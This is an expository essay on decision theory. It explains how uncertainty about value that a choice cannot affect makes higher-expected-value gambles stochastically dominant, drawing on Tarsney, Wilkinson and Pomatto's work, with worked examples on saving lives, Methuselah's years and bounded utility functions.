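# Which goals give an agent background uncertainty

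## Background uncertainty and how it changes a choice

In decision theory, an agent has background uncertainty when it cares about value that its present choice does not affect and does not know how much of that value there is. For example, a donor may want the world to contain as much happiness as possible. A donation to a clinic adds a little, but almost all the happiness that exists or ever will exist is unaffected by it, and the donor has only a very vague idea how much there is.

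Her ignorance can matter a great deal, even though the unknown amount is the same whether she donates or not. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020), a working paper, proves that enough uncertainty of this kind can make a gamble with a higher expected value better at every level of payoff, so that even a very cautious agent has to take it. Tarsney notes that Pomatto and colleagues found the effect independently at about the same time. His curriculum vitae (2025) lists a further paper on moral choice under background uncertainty, *Expected Value, to a Point*, as forthcoming in *Noûs*.

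Whether an agent is in the donor's position depends on its goals. A plumber who cares only that one tap stops dripping has almost no background uncertainty.

### Expected value, caution and dominance

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 50% chance of paying 10 dollars has an expected value of 5 dollars. An agent's risk attitude is how it trades the size of a payoff against the chance of getting it. A risk-neutral agent ranks options by expected value alone, while a cautious (or risk-averse) agent will give up some expected value for a safer spread of payoffs.

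According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, agents should maximise expected utility under orthodox decision theory. Utility is a number that represents how an agent ranks its prospects, and it need not increase in proportion to dollars or lives. The theory therefore permits almost any attitude to risk. Someone who wants only to save lives, and who counts every life equally, can obey the standard axioms and still prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney finds this hard to accept, and he is interested in background uncertainty largely because he hopes it can rule out such preferences without simply stipulating that everyone must be risk-neutral.

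Tarsney uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every payoff level, it is at least as likely to pay that much or more, and for some level it is more likely. His example is two tickets on a single toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays 1 dollar if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays 2 dollars if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. Both tickets are certain to pay at least 0 dollars and have a 50% chance of paying at least 1 dollar, but only the Tails ticket can pay 2 dollars. So the Tails ticket dominates, even though the Heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads.

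Choosing the Heads ticket would be very hard to defend, because the other ticket gives at least as good a chance of reaching any sum the buyer hopes for. Tarsney calls the rule against choosing dominated options almost entirely uncontroversial, and the best-known rivals to expected utility, such as Buchak's risk-weighted theory, satisfy it too. The challenges he mentions concern special cases, such as gambles with no finite expected value and outcomes that cannot be compared. For an agent who obeys the standard axioms and prefers more to less, no attitude to risk justifies taking a dominated option, and if neither option dominates the other, each is the better choice under some attitude to risk.

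Tarsney goes further and defends a dominance-only view, on which an option is permissible exactly when no available option stochastically dominates it. Without background uncertainty, this view seems far too permissive, since it allows the 51% chance of saving 10 people. His case for it depends on what changes when background uncertainty is included. But his results matter even to those who reject the view, because they rely on the rule against dominated options, which nearly everyone accepts.

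### Simple payoff and background payoff

The simple payoff is the part of the outcome that comes from the option chosen. The background payoff is the part of what the agent cares about that is the same whichever option it chooses. Tarsney gives the example of a young woman choosing a fund for her retirement savings who cares, in this context, only about her net worth when she retires. The simple payoff of buying into a fund is what those shares will be worth at that date. Her background payoff is the value of everything else she will own. Her net worth will be the sum of the two, and she doesn't know either amount in advance.

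The mathematics depends on two assumptions. The first is that the size of the background payoff is statistically independent of the choice and of how the chosen option turns out. In the retirement case, this fails if the rest of her money is in the same stock market as the fund, because a good year for one will usually be a good year for the other. Happiness in distant places and times fits the assumption better, since it has little to do with whether one donation succeeds.

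The other assumption is additivity: the overall payoff is the simple payoff plus the background payoff. Tarsney argues that this demands less than it appears to. It mainly requires that when two outcomes have the same background payoff, the simple payoffs alone determine which is better, and that when they have the same simple payoff, the background payoffs alone do. It does not presuppose that value comes in natural units. Additivity also lets the agent be as cautious as it likes about the total. For example, a woman's net worth is a sum, but if she dreads a poor old age, she may care far more about the difference between 50,000 and 100,000 dollars than about the difference between 1,000,000 and 1,050,000.

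### The Basic Gamble

Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take an option that will save two lives with probability one half and cause one death with probability one half. The lives are all of equal value and nothing else is at stake. Tarsney calls this option the Basic Gamble.

The gamble has an expected value of half a life. Without background uncertainty, neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to yield 2 or more and doing nothing is more likely to yield 0 or more. A cautious person may decline the gamble.

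Suppose the agent cares about the total number of lives that go well, with an unknown number in the background. The background can be drawn as a curve that is high over likely totals and low over unlikely ones. If the agent does nothing, this curve describes the overall payoff. The curve for the gamble is the sum of two half-height copies, one shifted two units to the right for the outcome in which the gamble saves two people, and the other shifted one unit to the left for the outcome in which it kills one. The new curve is, on the whole, slightly to the right of the old one.

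"On the whole" is not enough for dominance, which has to hold level by level. So pick any total, x, and ask how the gamble changes the chance of ending at x or above. It helps when the background falls short of x by no more than two lives and the gamble comes off. It hurts when the background reaches x with less than one life to spare and the gamble goes wrong. Each outcome of the gamble has probability one half whatever the background is, so the halves cancel, and the gamble improves the chance of reaching x exactly when

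P(x − 2 ≤ background < x) > P(x ≤ background < x + 1).

If the inequality holds at every x, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

Suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10 lives. The density of a Laplace distribution falls by the same proportion with each equal step away from the centre, and the scale sets how slowly it falls. The chance that the background lies in the two-unit stretch just below −20 is about 1.23%, and the chance that it lies in the one-unit stretch just above is about 0.71%. The gamble therefore makes a total of −20 or better more likely, by about a quarter of a percentage point. An agent who cares only about avoiding a total worse than −20 should take the gamble, and with this background the same is true for any other level.

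### Why the tails must be large and the spread wide

To the right of the peak, the inequality always holds, because the helpful stretch is twice as long as the harmful one and nearer the peak, where the curve is higher. To the left, the harmful stretch is nearer the peak. The inequality can fail there if the curve climbs so steeply that the area under it is larger over the one-unit harmful stretch than over the two-unit helpful stretch.

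Tarsney gives a sufficient condition: the density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of 3 lives. If the tail is exponential and the density grows by a factor z with each life toward the centre, the inequality reduces to z² < z + 1, which holds exactly when z is below the golden ratio, about 1.618. For a Laplace distribution, this means a scale above roughly 2.1 lives. That is a tiny spread given how little most people know about the number of lives going well anywhere.

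The size of the background's tails and its dispersion both matter here. A background has large tails when the probability of extreme payoffs falls off no faster than exponentially. Tarsney's formal definition requires a finite limit on the proportional rate at which the probability density changes from point to point. Dispersion is how spread out the background is, which Tarsney measures by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Large tails limit the proportional steepness of the density curve, and stretching the curve lowers that limit as far as one likes.

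The Basic Gamble dominates only if the background has both properties. A Laplace background with a scale of 1 has large tails, but its density grows by a factor of 2.7 per life on the left, so the gamble does not dominate. A normal distribution, or bell curve, lacks large tails. However wide it is, its density falls at an ever faster proportional rate with distance from the mean, so it becomes steeper than the golden-ratio limit far enough to the left. With a standard deviation of 100 lives, this happens about 4,800 lives below the mean. Below that point, the gamble slightly lowers the chance of reaching each level. Doubling the standard deviation moves that point four times as far from the mean but does not eliminate it.

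Dominance constrains very cautious people only because it holds at every level, including the levels they fear most. A failure 48 standard deviations below the mean therefore matters, even though nobody will ever be there. Someone who cared above all about avoiding that region could decline the gamble without breaking any rule that the argument relies on.

Even a modest background can leave little room for risk attitudes to affect a choice. Tarsney considered a variant of the Basic Gamble that still causes one death with probability one half but saves two lives with some smaller probability p, and otherwise does nothing. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing once p exceeds 0.25. For the background he took a Laplace distribution with a 95% interval of plus or minus 500 lives, which corresponds to a scale of about 167. The gamble then dominates once p exceeds about 0.25226. (In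 the notation above, the threshold is z²/(2z + 2), where z is the growth factor per life; a scale of 167 gives a z of 1.006 and hence his figure.) A cautious agent may still refuse when p is between 0.25 and 0.25226, but above that, refusing means choosing a dominated option. Without a background, risk attitudes could decide the choice for any p from 0.25 up to 0.5.

Heavier tails do not tighten the constraint further. Tarsney repeated the calculation with a Cauchy distribution, which has far heavier tails than exponential, and gave it the same 95% interval. The threshold rose slightly, to about 0.25969, because a Cauchy distribution with that interval is more concentrated around its centre. Its 25th and 75th percentiles are about 79 lives apart, compared with about 231 for the Laplace. Once the tails are heavy enough, the threshold depends mostly on how spread out the middle of the distribution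 is.

His Sufficiency Theorem covers the general case. One option dominates another whenever the ratio of its expected upside to its expected downside exceeds the largest factor by which the background density changes across the range of simple payoffs at stake. So if the background has large tails and is wide enough, any option with higher expected value will dominate its rival.

### Methuselah's Choice

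The following example gives a sense of how wide the background uncertainty must be when the gamble is a long shot. Methuselah can have 100 additional happy years for certain, or a gamble that gives him 1,500 with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.9. The gamble has an expected value of 150 years. Without background uncertainty, neither option dominates, since the sure thing guarantees at least 100 years and only the gamble can deliver 1,500. Dominance therefore permits taking the 100 years, as many people would.

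Suppose, however, that Methuselah cares about the total number of happy years in his life, and that he is deeply uncertain how many there are apart from this choice. Suppose his uncertainty about this background total follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000 years, so he is 95% confident only that it lies within about 30,000 years of its central value. The chance that his lifetime total falls short of that central value is 49.5% with the sure thing and 49.3% with the gamble. The chance that it falls short of a level 20,000 years lower is 6.70% with the sure thing and 6.67% with the gamble. The chance that it reaches a level 20,000 years above the centre is 6.83% with the sure thing and 6.88% with the gamble. These differences are small, but the gamble does better at every other level too, so it dominates the sure thing.

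The smallest scale at which this happens follows from a short calculation. At any level on the left side of a Laplace distribution, an extra 100 years multiplies the chance of falling short by exp(−100/r), where r is the scale, and an extra 1,500 years multiplies it by exp(−1500/r). The sure thing does the first of these. The gamble does the second with probability 0.1 and leaves the chance as it was with probability 0.9. So the gamble is at least as good on the left when

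0.1·exp(−1500/r) + 0.9 ≤ exp(−100/r).

A single inequality covers the whole left side of the distribution because the level has dropped out. Both sides of the inequality are about 0.9387 when r is 1,582, and it holds strictly for larger r. At that scale, the gamble is already ahead on the right side of the distribution, so the result depends on the left side.

The gamble therefore dominates once the scale reaches about 1,580 years, roughly 16 times the sure payoff. At that scale, the 25th and 75th percentiles are about 2,190 years apart, or 22 times the sure payoff. Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem uses only the range of payoffs and the upside and downside. It guarantees dominance only from a scale of about 3,400 years, so it misses dominance at scales between about 1,580 and 3,400 years.

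The figure of 16 is a rough guide for gambles like this one, where the prize is 15 times the sure payoff and the expected value is 1.5 times the sure payoff. If the gamble's advantage in expected value is smaller, the background uncertainty must be wider. With a prize of 1,100 years, the gamble would be worth 110 expected years against a sure 100, and the scale of the background uncertainty would have to be about 5,100 years, or about 51 times the sure payoff.

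The example is also awkward because a Laplace background has no lowest value, while Methuselah's happy years presumably do. If he knew that the other years of his life could not add up to less than zero, the sure thing would guarantee him a total of at least 100 and the gamble would not, so dominance would fail however wide the distribution was above zero. The calculation makes sense if bad years count against good ones and there is no limit to how many bad years there might be, which is a stretch for a single life.

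### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Keep the expected value of Methuselah's gamble at 150 years, but make the prize larger and the chance of winning it smaller. The background he needs grows quickly:

| Chance of winning | Prize (years) | Smallest scale for dominance (years) | Multiple of the sure 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 1,580 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 17,000 | 170 |
| 0.001 | 150,000 | 171,000 | 1,710 |

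Tarsney found the same pattern for the Basic Gamble when he raised the number of lives it might save from 2 to 2,000 and kept the 50% chance of causing a death. With the Laplace background of plus or minus 500 lives, the gamble has the higher expected value once the chance of success passes 0.00025, but it dominates only above about 0.0030, a threshold about 12 times as high. When the gamble could save only 2 lives, the two thresholds differed by less than 1%.

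A bigger prize cannot make up for this. If Methuselah had a 10% chance of infinitely many happy years, the prize term in the inequality above would vanish, but the scale would still have to be at least 950 years. Once the prize is very large compared with the spread of the background, only its probability matters.

Tarsney's Necessity Theorem is the general result that one option can dominate another only if the most by which it raises the chance of reaching any given simple payoff exceeds the most by which its downside lowers the chance of reaching any given total. A long shot that succeeds with probability p can raise the chance of a simple payoff by at most p. If its downside lowers the chance of reaching some total by more than p, it cannot dominate, however large the prize. Tarsney derives from this a rule of thumb that the smallest probability at which a long shot can dominate a sure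 benefit is roughly the sure benefit divided by the dispersion of the background. If the sure benefit is 10 lives and the dispersion is equivalent to a billion lives, the threshold is about one in a hundred million.

This gives the dominance-only view an answer to a standard problem for expected value. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises an enormous reward in exchange for your wallet, and raises the promised sum until handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. An agent who maximises expected value must hand over the wallet unless its confidence in the promise shrinks as fast as the sum grows. An agent who need only avoid dominated options may refuse once the probability drops below the threshold, however much more the stranger promises.

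The threshold depends on the background, though, and a very wide background can bring some very long shots within the rule. Tarsney considers a choice between saving 100 lives for certain and lowering the probability of a catastrophe that would end human civilisation by one in a billion, where survival might allow 10⁵² future lives. The long shot is likely to dominate if the dispersion of the background is well above 100 billion lives. If the reduction is only one in 10³⁰, the expected value is still 10²² lives, but by the same rule of thumb the dispersion must be about 10³² lives. Tarsney thinks a dispersion of 100 billion is quite plausible for an agent who is uncertain about the total value in the universe. He thinks it more plausible that such an agent may turn down the one-in-10³⁰ gamble and save the hundred people.

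## Agents who value the total good of the world

The donor in the previous section, who wants the world to contain as much happiness as possible, values the total good of the world. An agent with this goal adds up the good in every being's life, subtracts the bad, and prefers the outcome with the larger sum. The goal is impartial, so a happy year counts the same in any country, century or galaxy. A life that a stranger saves also counts as much as one the agent saves herself. Tarsney uses the term "aggregative consequentialism" for the theory that an act's worth depends only on this sum. The best-known version is classical utilitarianism, in which welfare is the only good.

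An agent who values the total good of the world has a background payoff in every choice she makes. The total is whatever her option adds plus everything else, so additivity holds automatically. Everything else includes the lives of all the animals that have ever existed, the lives on any other inhabited planets, and the results of decisions that other people have yet to make. Someone who cares only about her own village can ignore most of this, but an agent who values the total good would have to know the whole sum to be free of background uncertainty. Independence is easiest to defend for the past and for regions of space that nothing on Earth will ever affect.

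The total can also be negative, because misery may outweigh happiness, and the total has no obvious lowest value. A known lowest value would rule out dominance over a sure benefit, as it did for Methuselah's happy years.

### Why the tails should be large

Tarsney gives three arguments that uncertainty about this total has large tails. In one, he compares the hypothesis that the total lies between −18,946,867,974,834 and −18,946,867,974,835 lives, where a life is the value of saving one typical happy person, with the hypothesis that it lies one unit lower. If the tails were not large, the agent would have to think one such hypothesis far more probable than its neighbour, by a ratio that grows without limit as the totals become more extreme. She has no evidence that could justify such fine distinctions.

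However, the totals at which thin tails cause trouble can be extremely remote. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of a billion lives, neighbouring totals differ in probability by a factor of 2 only at about 7 × 10¹⁷ lives from the mean. Nobody has real opinions about totals like that, so the argument has to be about which opinions the evidence would support. The argument also assumes that no total is impossible. An agent who was sure the universe was too small to contain more than a certain amount of misery would have a lowest value after all.

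Tarsney addresses that possibility with an argument from cosmology. If space curves back on itself, the universe is finite, and weaker curvature means a larger universe. He uses a prior (a probability distribution held before seeing the data) from the cosmologists Vardanyan and colleagues, who treat all values of the curvature parameter between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The volume of the universe is proportional to this parameter to the power −3/2, so the volume exceeds V only if the parameter is below some multiple of V^(−2/3). Under the uniform prior, the probability of this is also proportional to V^(−2/3), so the density is proportional to V^(−5/3). The chance that the universe exceeds a given volume therefore falls only a hundredfold when that volume grows a thousandfold, far more slowly than an exponential tail. Observations do not change the tail much, since they cannot measure the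 curvature parameter more finely than about one part in ten thousand and so cannot distinguish between very large universes.

If an agent's uncertainty about the volume of the universe is heavy-tailed, then its uncertainty about the total good is heavy-tailed too, given two further assumptions. The number of beings per galaxy must not fall sharply as the universe gets larger, and the agent must give some probability to average welfare being positive and some to its being negative. Tarsney considers the assumption about welfare unassailable and knows of no reason to doubt the one about the number of beings.

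The argument doesn't depend heavily on the uniform prior. Any prior whose density near zero curvature is finite and above zero gives the same V^(−5/3) tail, because only very weak curvature produces very large universes. For the tail to be thinner than exponential, the prior probability of a curvature below ω would have to shrink faster than exp(−c/ω^(3/2)) for every constant c, which is an oddly specific opinion to hold without evidence. A prior that excluded all curvatures below some positive value would weaken the argument more, because it would limit the size of the universe, but Tarsney knows of no cosmologist who has proposed such a limit.

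His remaining argument is that an agent who is unsure which distribution is right should average the candidates, weighted by how much she believes each, and that far enough from the centre, the candidate with the heaviest tail makes up most of the average. With a bell-curve background and a standard deviation of 100 lives, the Basic Gamble failed to dominate because of totals about 48 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose the agent gives a one-in-a-million probability to a Laplace distribution with the same centre and a scale of 1,000 lives, and the rest to the bell curve. Beyond about 5.7 standard deviations from the mean, the Laplace part contributes most of the density. The density then never changes by more than about 6% per life, far below the golden-ratio limit, so the gamble dominates. It is therefore enough for the agent to give some credence to a distribution with large tails,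 even if she thinks another distribution is far more likely.

### How uncertain the total is

Dominance needs high dispersion as well as large tails. Tarsney thinks the case for high dispersion is stronger than the case for large tails, and he points to three sources of high dispersion.

The most familiar source of background uncertainty is Earth's past. About 10¹¹ humans have lived. At least 10¹¹ mammals and 10¹³ vertebrates are alive now, which suggests more than 10¹⁸ mammals and 10²¹ vertebrates over history. Even the present numbers are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Insects may have welfare too. Nobody can say with confidence whether the average life among these creatures has been good or bad.

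Life elsewhere adds more uncertainty, since the number of inhabited planets, the number of inhabitants per planet and their average welfare are unknown.

The results of other people's future choices add uncertainty too. If these results are independent, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of choices. A million choices, each with a standard deviation of 10 lives, have a combined standard deviation of 10,000 lives. This is large compared with the uncertainty from any one choice but small compared with the uncertainty about animals. If each choice has only a limited range of outcomes, the sum also cannot produce large tails by itself.

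Tarsney concludes that the dispersion must be at least about 10⁹ lives, and may be very much larger. This figure does not depend on the curvature prior. That prior has a very heavy tail, but the middle half of the possible volumes spans only about a fivefold range, from about 1.5 to 8 times the smallest volume that the evidence allows. Uncertainty about life on Earth is easily enough to reach 10⁹. If the agent's 25th and 75th percentiles for the welfare of the average past human differ by one hundredth of a happy life, her uncertainty about human history alone has a dispersion of about 10⁹ lives. If she counts mammals, a gap of one billionth of a happy human life per mammal is enough.

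### What this does to real choices

Suppose a donor can save 10 lives for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,100. The gamble saves 11 lives in expectation but will probably save nobody, so a cautious donor may prefer the sure option. With a Laplace background and a dispersion of 10⁹ lives, however, the gamble dominates the sure option. Its expected upside relative to the sure option is 10% larger than its expected downside, and by Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem an advantage of about two parts in a million would be enough. Even with 100 million lives at stake, an advantage of about 15% is enough. A donor who values the total good therefore has very little room for caution in ordinary charitable choices.

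She has more room when the gamble is a long shot. The rule of thumb from the previous section, that a long shot can dominate only if its probability is above roughly the sure benefit divided by the dispersion, comes from a simple comparison. Let the sure benefit be s, let the long shot succeed with probability p, and suppose that success would carry the total past any level of interest. Choosing the long shot raises the chance of reaching a total x if

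p × P > P(x − s ≤ background < x).

The left side of the inequality is the chance that the background falls short of x and the long shot succeeds. The right side is the chance that the background falls short of x by no more than the size of the sure benefit. For a Laplace background, the inequality holds at every x once p exceeds about 1.4 times s divided by the dispersion. For a Cauchy background, the multiple is nearly the same.

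The threshold depends heavily on what the agent includes in the background. The table below gives rough thresholds for Tarsney's choice between saving 100 lives and making the end of civilisation slightly less likely. The rows for animals assume that the agent's percentiles for average welfare are one hundredth of a happy human life apart.

| Source of uncertainty | Dispersion (lives) | Threshold probability | Must she take a one-in-a-billion chance? |
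|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's lower bound | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | No |
| Past mammals | 10¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ | Yes |
| Past vertebrates | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁷ | Yes |

With the lower bound, the agent may save the hundred people. If she is even slightly unsure how well the lives of mammals have gone, she must take the long shot. In all three cases she may refuse a chance of one in 10³⁰.

### When a choice is evidence about other choices

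These results assume that the background is independent of the choice. Whether it is may depend on which probabilities the agent should use. Under causal decision theory, she considers only what her choice would cause. Under evidential decision theory, she treats her choice as evidence about how likely each outcome is.

The standard illustration is Newcomb's Problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Your choice cannot change what is in the closed box, so a causal decision theorist takes both. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million.

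In a large universe, many agents probably resemble you and face similar choices. Your choosing a gamble is evidence that they will choose similar ones. The results of their choices are part of the total good, so the background is no longer independent of your choice. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that evidential decision theory then leads to risk neutrality for a different reason, at least for moral choices.

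Suppose you can rescue one person for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of rescuing 38. If your utility is the square root of the total number of lives saved, the sure rescue has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble only about 0.17. But if 1,000 agents will all choose as you do, with independent results, the sure rescues have a utility of about 31.6 and the gambles an expected utility of about 31.9. With enough repetitions, the gambles will almost certainly save more lives overall, by the law of large numbers.

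This argument has limits when the number of agents is finite. Some attitudes to risk agree with expected value only if there are more agents than actually exist. Others never agree with it. With an exponential utility function, for example, an agent is equally cautious about a gamble however much good there already is. Repetition also makes little difference to a long shot until the number of similar agents is comparable to one divided by the probability of success. If a million agents each take a one-in-10³⁰ chance, they will almost certainly all fail.

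If there are infinitely many such agents, which Wilkinson considers likely given current cosmology, these limits disappear. He compares infinite worlds using Expansionism, which says that one world is better than another if, for any starting point, it has a larger sum of value within every sufficiently large region around that point. With infinitely many independent gambles, the option with the higher expected value then produces a better world with probability 1, so an agent must choose it under any theory that satisfies dominance. Unlike Tarsney's result, this leaves no threshold below which an agent may refuse a long shot.

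Wilkinson argues that the conclusion still holds if some agents' choices are only weakly correlated with yours, or if a minority of agents tend to choose the opposite. It also holds if the results of different agents' gambles are correlated, provided that the correlation fades with distance. If you are unsure whether there are infinitely many similar agents, a modest probability that there are is enough unless your attitude to risk is extreme, as it would be with some bounded utility functions. You could reject the argument by denying that your choice is evidence about others, perhaps because your desires already provide all the evidence. Wilkinson replies that how you respond to your desires is further evidence of how similar agents respond to theirs.

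An agent who doubts evidential decision theory may not be able to dismiss the argument. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist who is uncertain between evidential and causal decision theory should hedge, and should act on the evidential theory even if she thinks the causal one is significantly more likely.

Independence can also fail under causal decision theory, when the same unknown fact affects both the simple payoff and the background. Suppose a donor can either produce 1 unit of benefit for humans or help chickens, which produces 10 units if chickens are conscious and nothing otherwise. She thinks there is a 50% chance that chickens are conscious, so helping them has an expected value of 5 units. But if chickens are conscious, a great many past animals probably were too, which makes the background much more uncertain. Suppose the background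 has a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a scale of 10¹² if chickens are conscious and 10⁹ if they are not.

Neither option now dominates. Near the centre, the background density is a thousand times higher if chickens are not conscious, and this outweighs the larger benefit of helping chickens if they are. Helping humans therefore gives a better chance of reaching totals near the centre, even though its expected value is five times lower. If the background were independent of whether chickens are conscious, helping chickens would dominate. Many real choices about animals probably have this structure, so the case for near risk neutrality is weaker there than in choices between two ways of saving human lives.

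### Undefined and infinite totals

Under the curvature prior, the chance that the universe exceeds a volume V falls only as V^(−2/3), so slowly that the expected volume is infinite. If the average welfare could be positive or negative, the expected total good has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part, and their sum is undefined.

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, reaches a similar result without relying on the size of the universe. He models the far future as a collection of isolated settlements that may each die out or found others. As the universe expands, distant settlements can no longer affect one another, so no single disaster can destroy them all. If new settlements appear at least as often as existing ones die out, the probability of ever longer and more populous futures falls so slowly that the expected value is undefined, provided that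 those futures could be either good or bad. He acknowledges that the model is speculative, but giving it any probability above zero makes the expected value of the whole future undefined.

An agent who ranks options only by expected total good then cannot rank anything. She cannot say that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical consequences are equally good. Stochastic dominance can still rank the options in many of these cases, because it depends only on the probability of reaching each level of total good. Saving the child shifts the whole distribution upwards, so it dominates doing nothing. Reforming institutions so that future lives are more likely to be good than bad also dominates doing nothing, if it changes nothing else.

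Reducing the risk of extinction is harder to evaluate. If the future might contain either vast happiness or vast misery, a higher chance of survival makes both more likely, so neither option dominates the other before background uncertainty is added. Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem does not help, because he proves it for options with finitely many possible payoffs, and here the payoff of survival has no upper or lower limit. His example of the 10⁵² future lives avoids this problem by treating survival as certain to be good. Wilkinson shows that a utility function that flattens quickly enough at both extremes would rank all these options, but he prefers to extend expected value theory so that it can compare them and remain risk neutral.

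The total may also be infinite. If it is infinite whatever the agent does, and she represents all such totals by the same infinite value, no finite benefit changes it. Tarsney replies that dominance can still guide an agent who gives some probability to a finite world. Suppose the total has a 45% chance of being infinitely good, a 45% chance of being infinitely bad, and a 10% chance of being finite, in which case one option yields 10 and the other 11. The expected values are undefined, but the option that yields 11 dominates. If the agent cannot affect the probabilities of the infinite totals, she can choose as if the world were finite.

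This reply gives no weight to benefits in infinite worlds, which many people will find hard to accept. Expansionism does give them weight, but it creates a problem for background uncertainty. The Basic Gamble dominates because winning can lift the total from just below a given level to just above it. Under Expansionism, two possible infinite universes will typically be infinitely far apart in value or impossible to compare, so saving two lives cannot make up the difference. The agent could hold most of the universe fixed and consider only her uncertainty about a finite region, such as Earth's past. But a finite region can contain only so many creatures, so it is much harder to argue that its total has no lowest possible value. Tarsney acknowledges that extending his results to infinite worlds requires a theory of their value that nobody has yet.

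## Bounded goals

If an agent values the total good of the world, there is no obvious limit on how well or badly things can go. Other goals do have a limit. Whether it protects the agent from background uncertainty depends on what the limit applies to, and people use "bounded" for at least three different things.

An agent may have a bounded utility function over the total. It always prefers a larger total, but additions matter less and less as the total grows, and its utility never passes a ceiling. Losses likewise matter less and less as the total gets worse, and its utility never falls below a floor. An agent may instead want the total to reach a target and not care about anything beyond that. Or it may care about something that can only take values within a finite range, such as its mark in an exam.

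### A bounded utility function over the total

Suppose Methuselah's utility is arctan(T/100), where T is the number of his happy years minus the number of his unhappy years. This function is steep near zero and flattens out in both directions, staying between about −1.57 and 1.57. At T = 100, his utility is halfway from zero to its upper limit.

He again chooses between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. If he has no background, the sure thing has a utility of 0.785 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.150, so he takes the sure thing. If he has the Laplace background with a scale of 10,000 years, centred on zero, the sure thing has an expected utility of 0.0152 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.0215, so he prefers the gamble, even though his utility function is the same.

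The reversal happens because his background total is probably thousands of years from zero, where the function is almost flat and neither option changes his utility much. The choice matters mainly if the background is a little below zero and his simple payoff carries him across the steep part. A payoff of 1,500 years carries him across from about 15 times as many starting points as a payoff of 100 years, and he has a one in ten chance of getting the 1,500 years.

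This does not depend on the arctangent. For any smooth increasing utility function u with a floor,

expected utility = floor + ∫ u′(x) · P(total ≥ x) dx,

where u′(x) is the slope of the function at x. If one option dominates another, P(total ≥ x) is at least as high at every x and higher at some. The slope is never negative, so the integral cannot be smaller, and if the function is strictly increasing, the integral is larger. Changing the utility function changes how much weight each level gets, but no choice of weights can favour the dominated option.

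In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) say that one option dominates another if its expectation is at least as high under every increasing function for which both expectations are well defined. This includes every bounded increasing function, because bounded functions always have finite expectations.

The result is consistent with additivity, even though the arctangent of a sum is not the sum of two arctangents, because additivity is a condition only on the total. Tarsney points out that dominance depends only on the order of the payoffs, so any transformation that preserves the order also preserves dominance. His Sufficiency and Necessity Theorems use a scale on which the simple and background payoffs add up. For a bounded agent, one therefore applies the theorems to payoffs measured in years or lives, and the conclusion carries over to utility.

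Under some utility functions, an agent prefers the gamble before it becomes dominant. With the arctangent function above, Methuselah prefers it once the scale of his background reaches about 1,300 years. The earlier figure of about 1,580 years is the scale at which the gamble must be better under every increasing utility function with finite expectations.

Bounding still makes a difference to long shots:

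| Gamble | Background scale (years) | Expected utility of sure 100 years | Expected utility of gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 1,500 years | none | 0.785 | 0.150 |
| 10% chance of 1,500 years | 10,000 | 0.0152 | 0.0215 |
| 1% chance of 15,000 years | 10,000 | 0.0152 | 0.0121 |

The last gamble also has an expected value of 150 years, but Methuselah refuses it. If the chance of winning were 0.5%, he would refuse the gamble whatever the prize, because even infinitely many years would add only 0.0079 to his expected utility. A bounded utility function can justify such caution only when the gamble does not dominate, as is the case at these odds.

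### A function with a ceiling but no floor

The exponential function 1 − exp(−T/c) looks like a counterexample. It has a ceiling of 1, and the constant c sets how cautious the agent is: the smaller c is, the more cautious the agent. Because the background B is independent of the simple payoff S,

E[1 − exp(−T/c)] = 1 − E[exp(−B/c)] × E[exp(−S/c)].

The background appears only as a factor that is the same for both options, so it seems to have no effect on their ranking, and an agent with this function could ignore the rest of the universe. With c at 500 years and no background, Methuselah's sure thing has a utility of 0.181 and the gamble 0.095. The sure thing would still be better if both were multiplied by a common factor.

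However, the factor has to be finite. Far to the left of the centre, exp(−B/c) grows by a factor of e every c years, while the density of a Laplace background with scale r shrinks by a factor of e every r years. If r is at least as large as c, the expectation is therefore infinite. With c at 500 and r at 10,000, both options have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the agent's rule doesn't rank them, but dominance still favours the gamble.

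The agent's own point of indifference shows how closely the two results fit together. When expectations are finite, she is indifferent between the sure thing and the gamble if

0.1·exp(−1500/c) + 0.9 = exp(−100/c).

This is the equation that gave the smallest background scale for dominance, with c in place of r, so the solution is again about 1,582 years. She refuses the gamble only if c is below 1,582, and her expected utility is finite only if c is above r. So if r is above 1,582, every agent with an exponential utility function and finite expected utility accepts the gamble.

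Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, prove a general version of this. They measure the riskiness of a gamble by the value of c at which an agent with an exponential function is indifferent to it, an index from Aumann and Serrano. They measure the size of a background by how slowly its density rises from the left, which for a Laplace distribution is its scale. If a gamble has a positive expected value and its riskiness is no greater than the size of the background, accepting it is dominant. For example, a person with a Laplace background must accept an even chance of winning 11 dollars or losing 10 once the standard deviation of her wealth reaches 156 dollars. For Methuselah, the relevant gamble is the difference between his options, a 10% chance of gaining 1,400 years and a 90% chance of losing 100.

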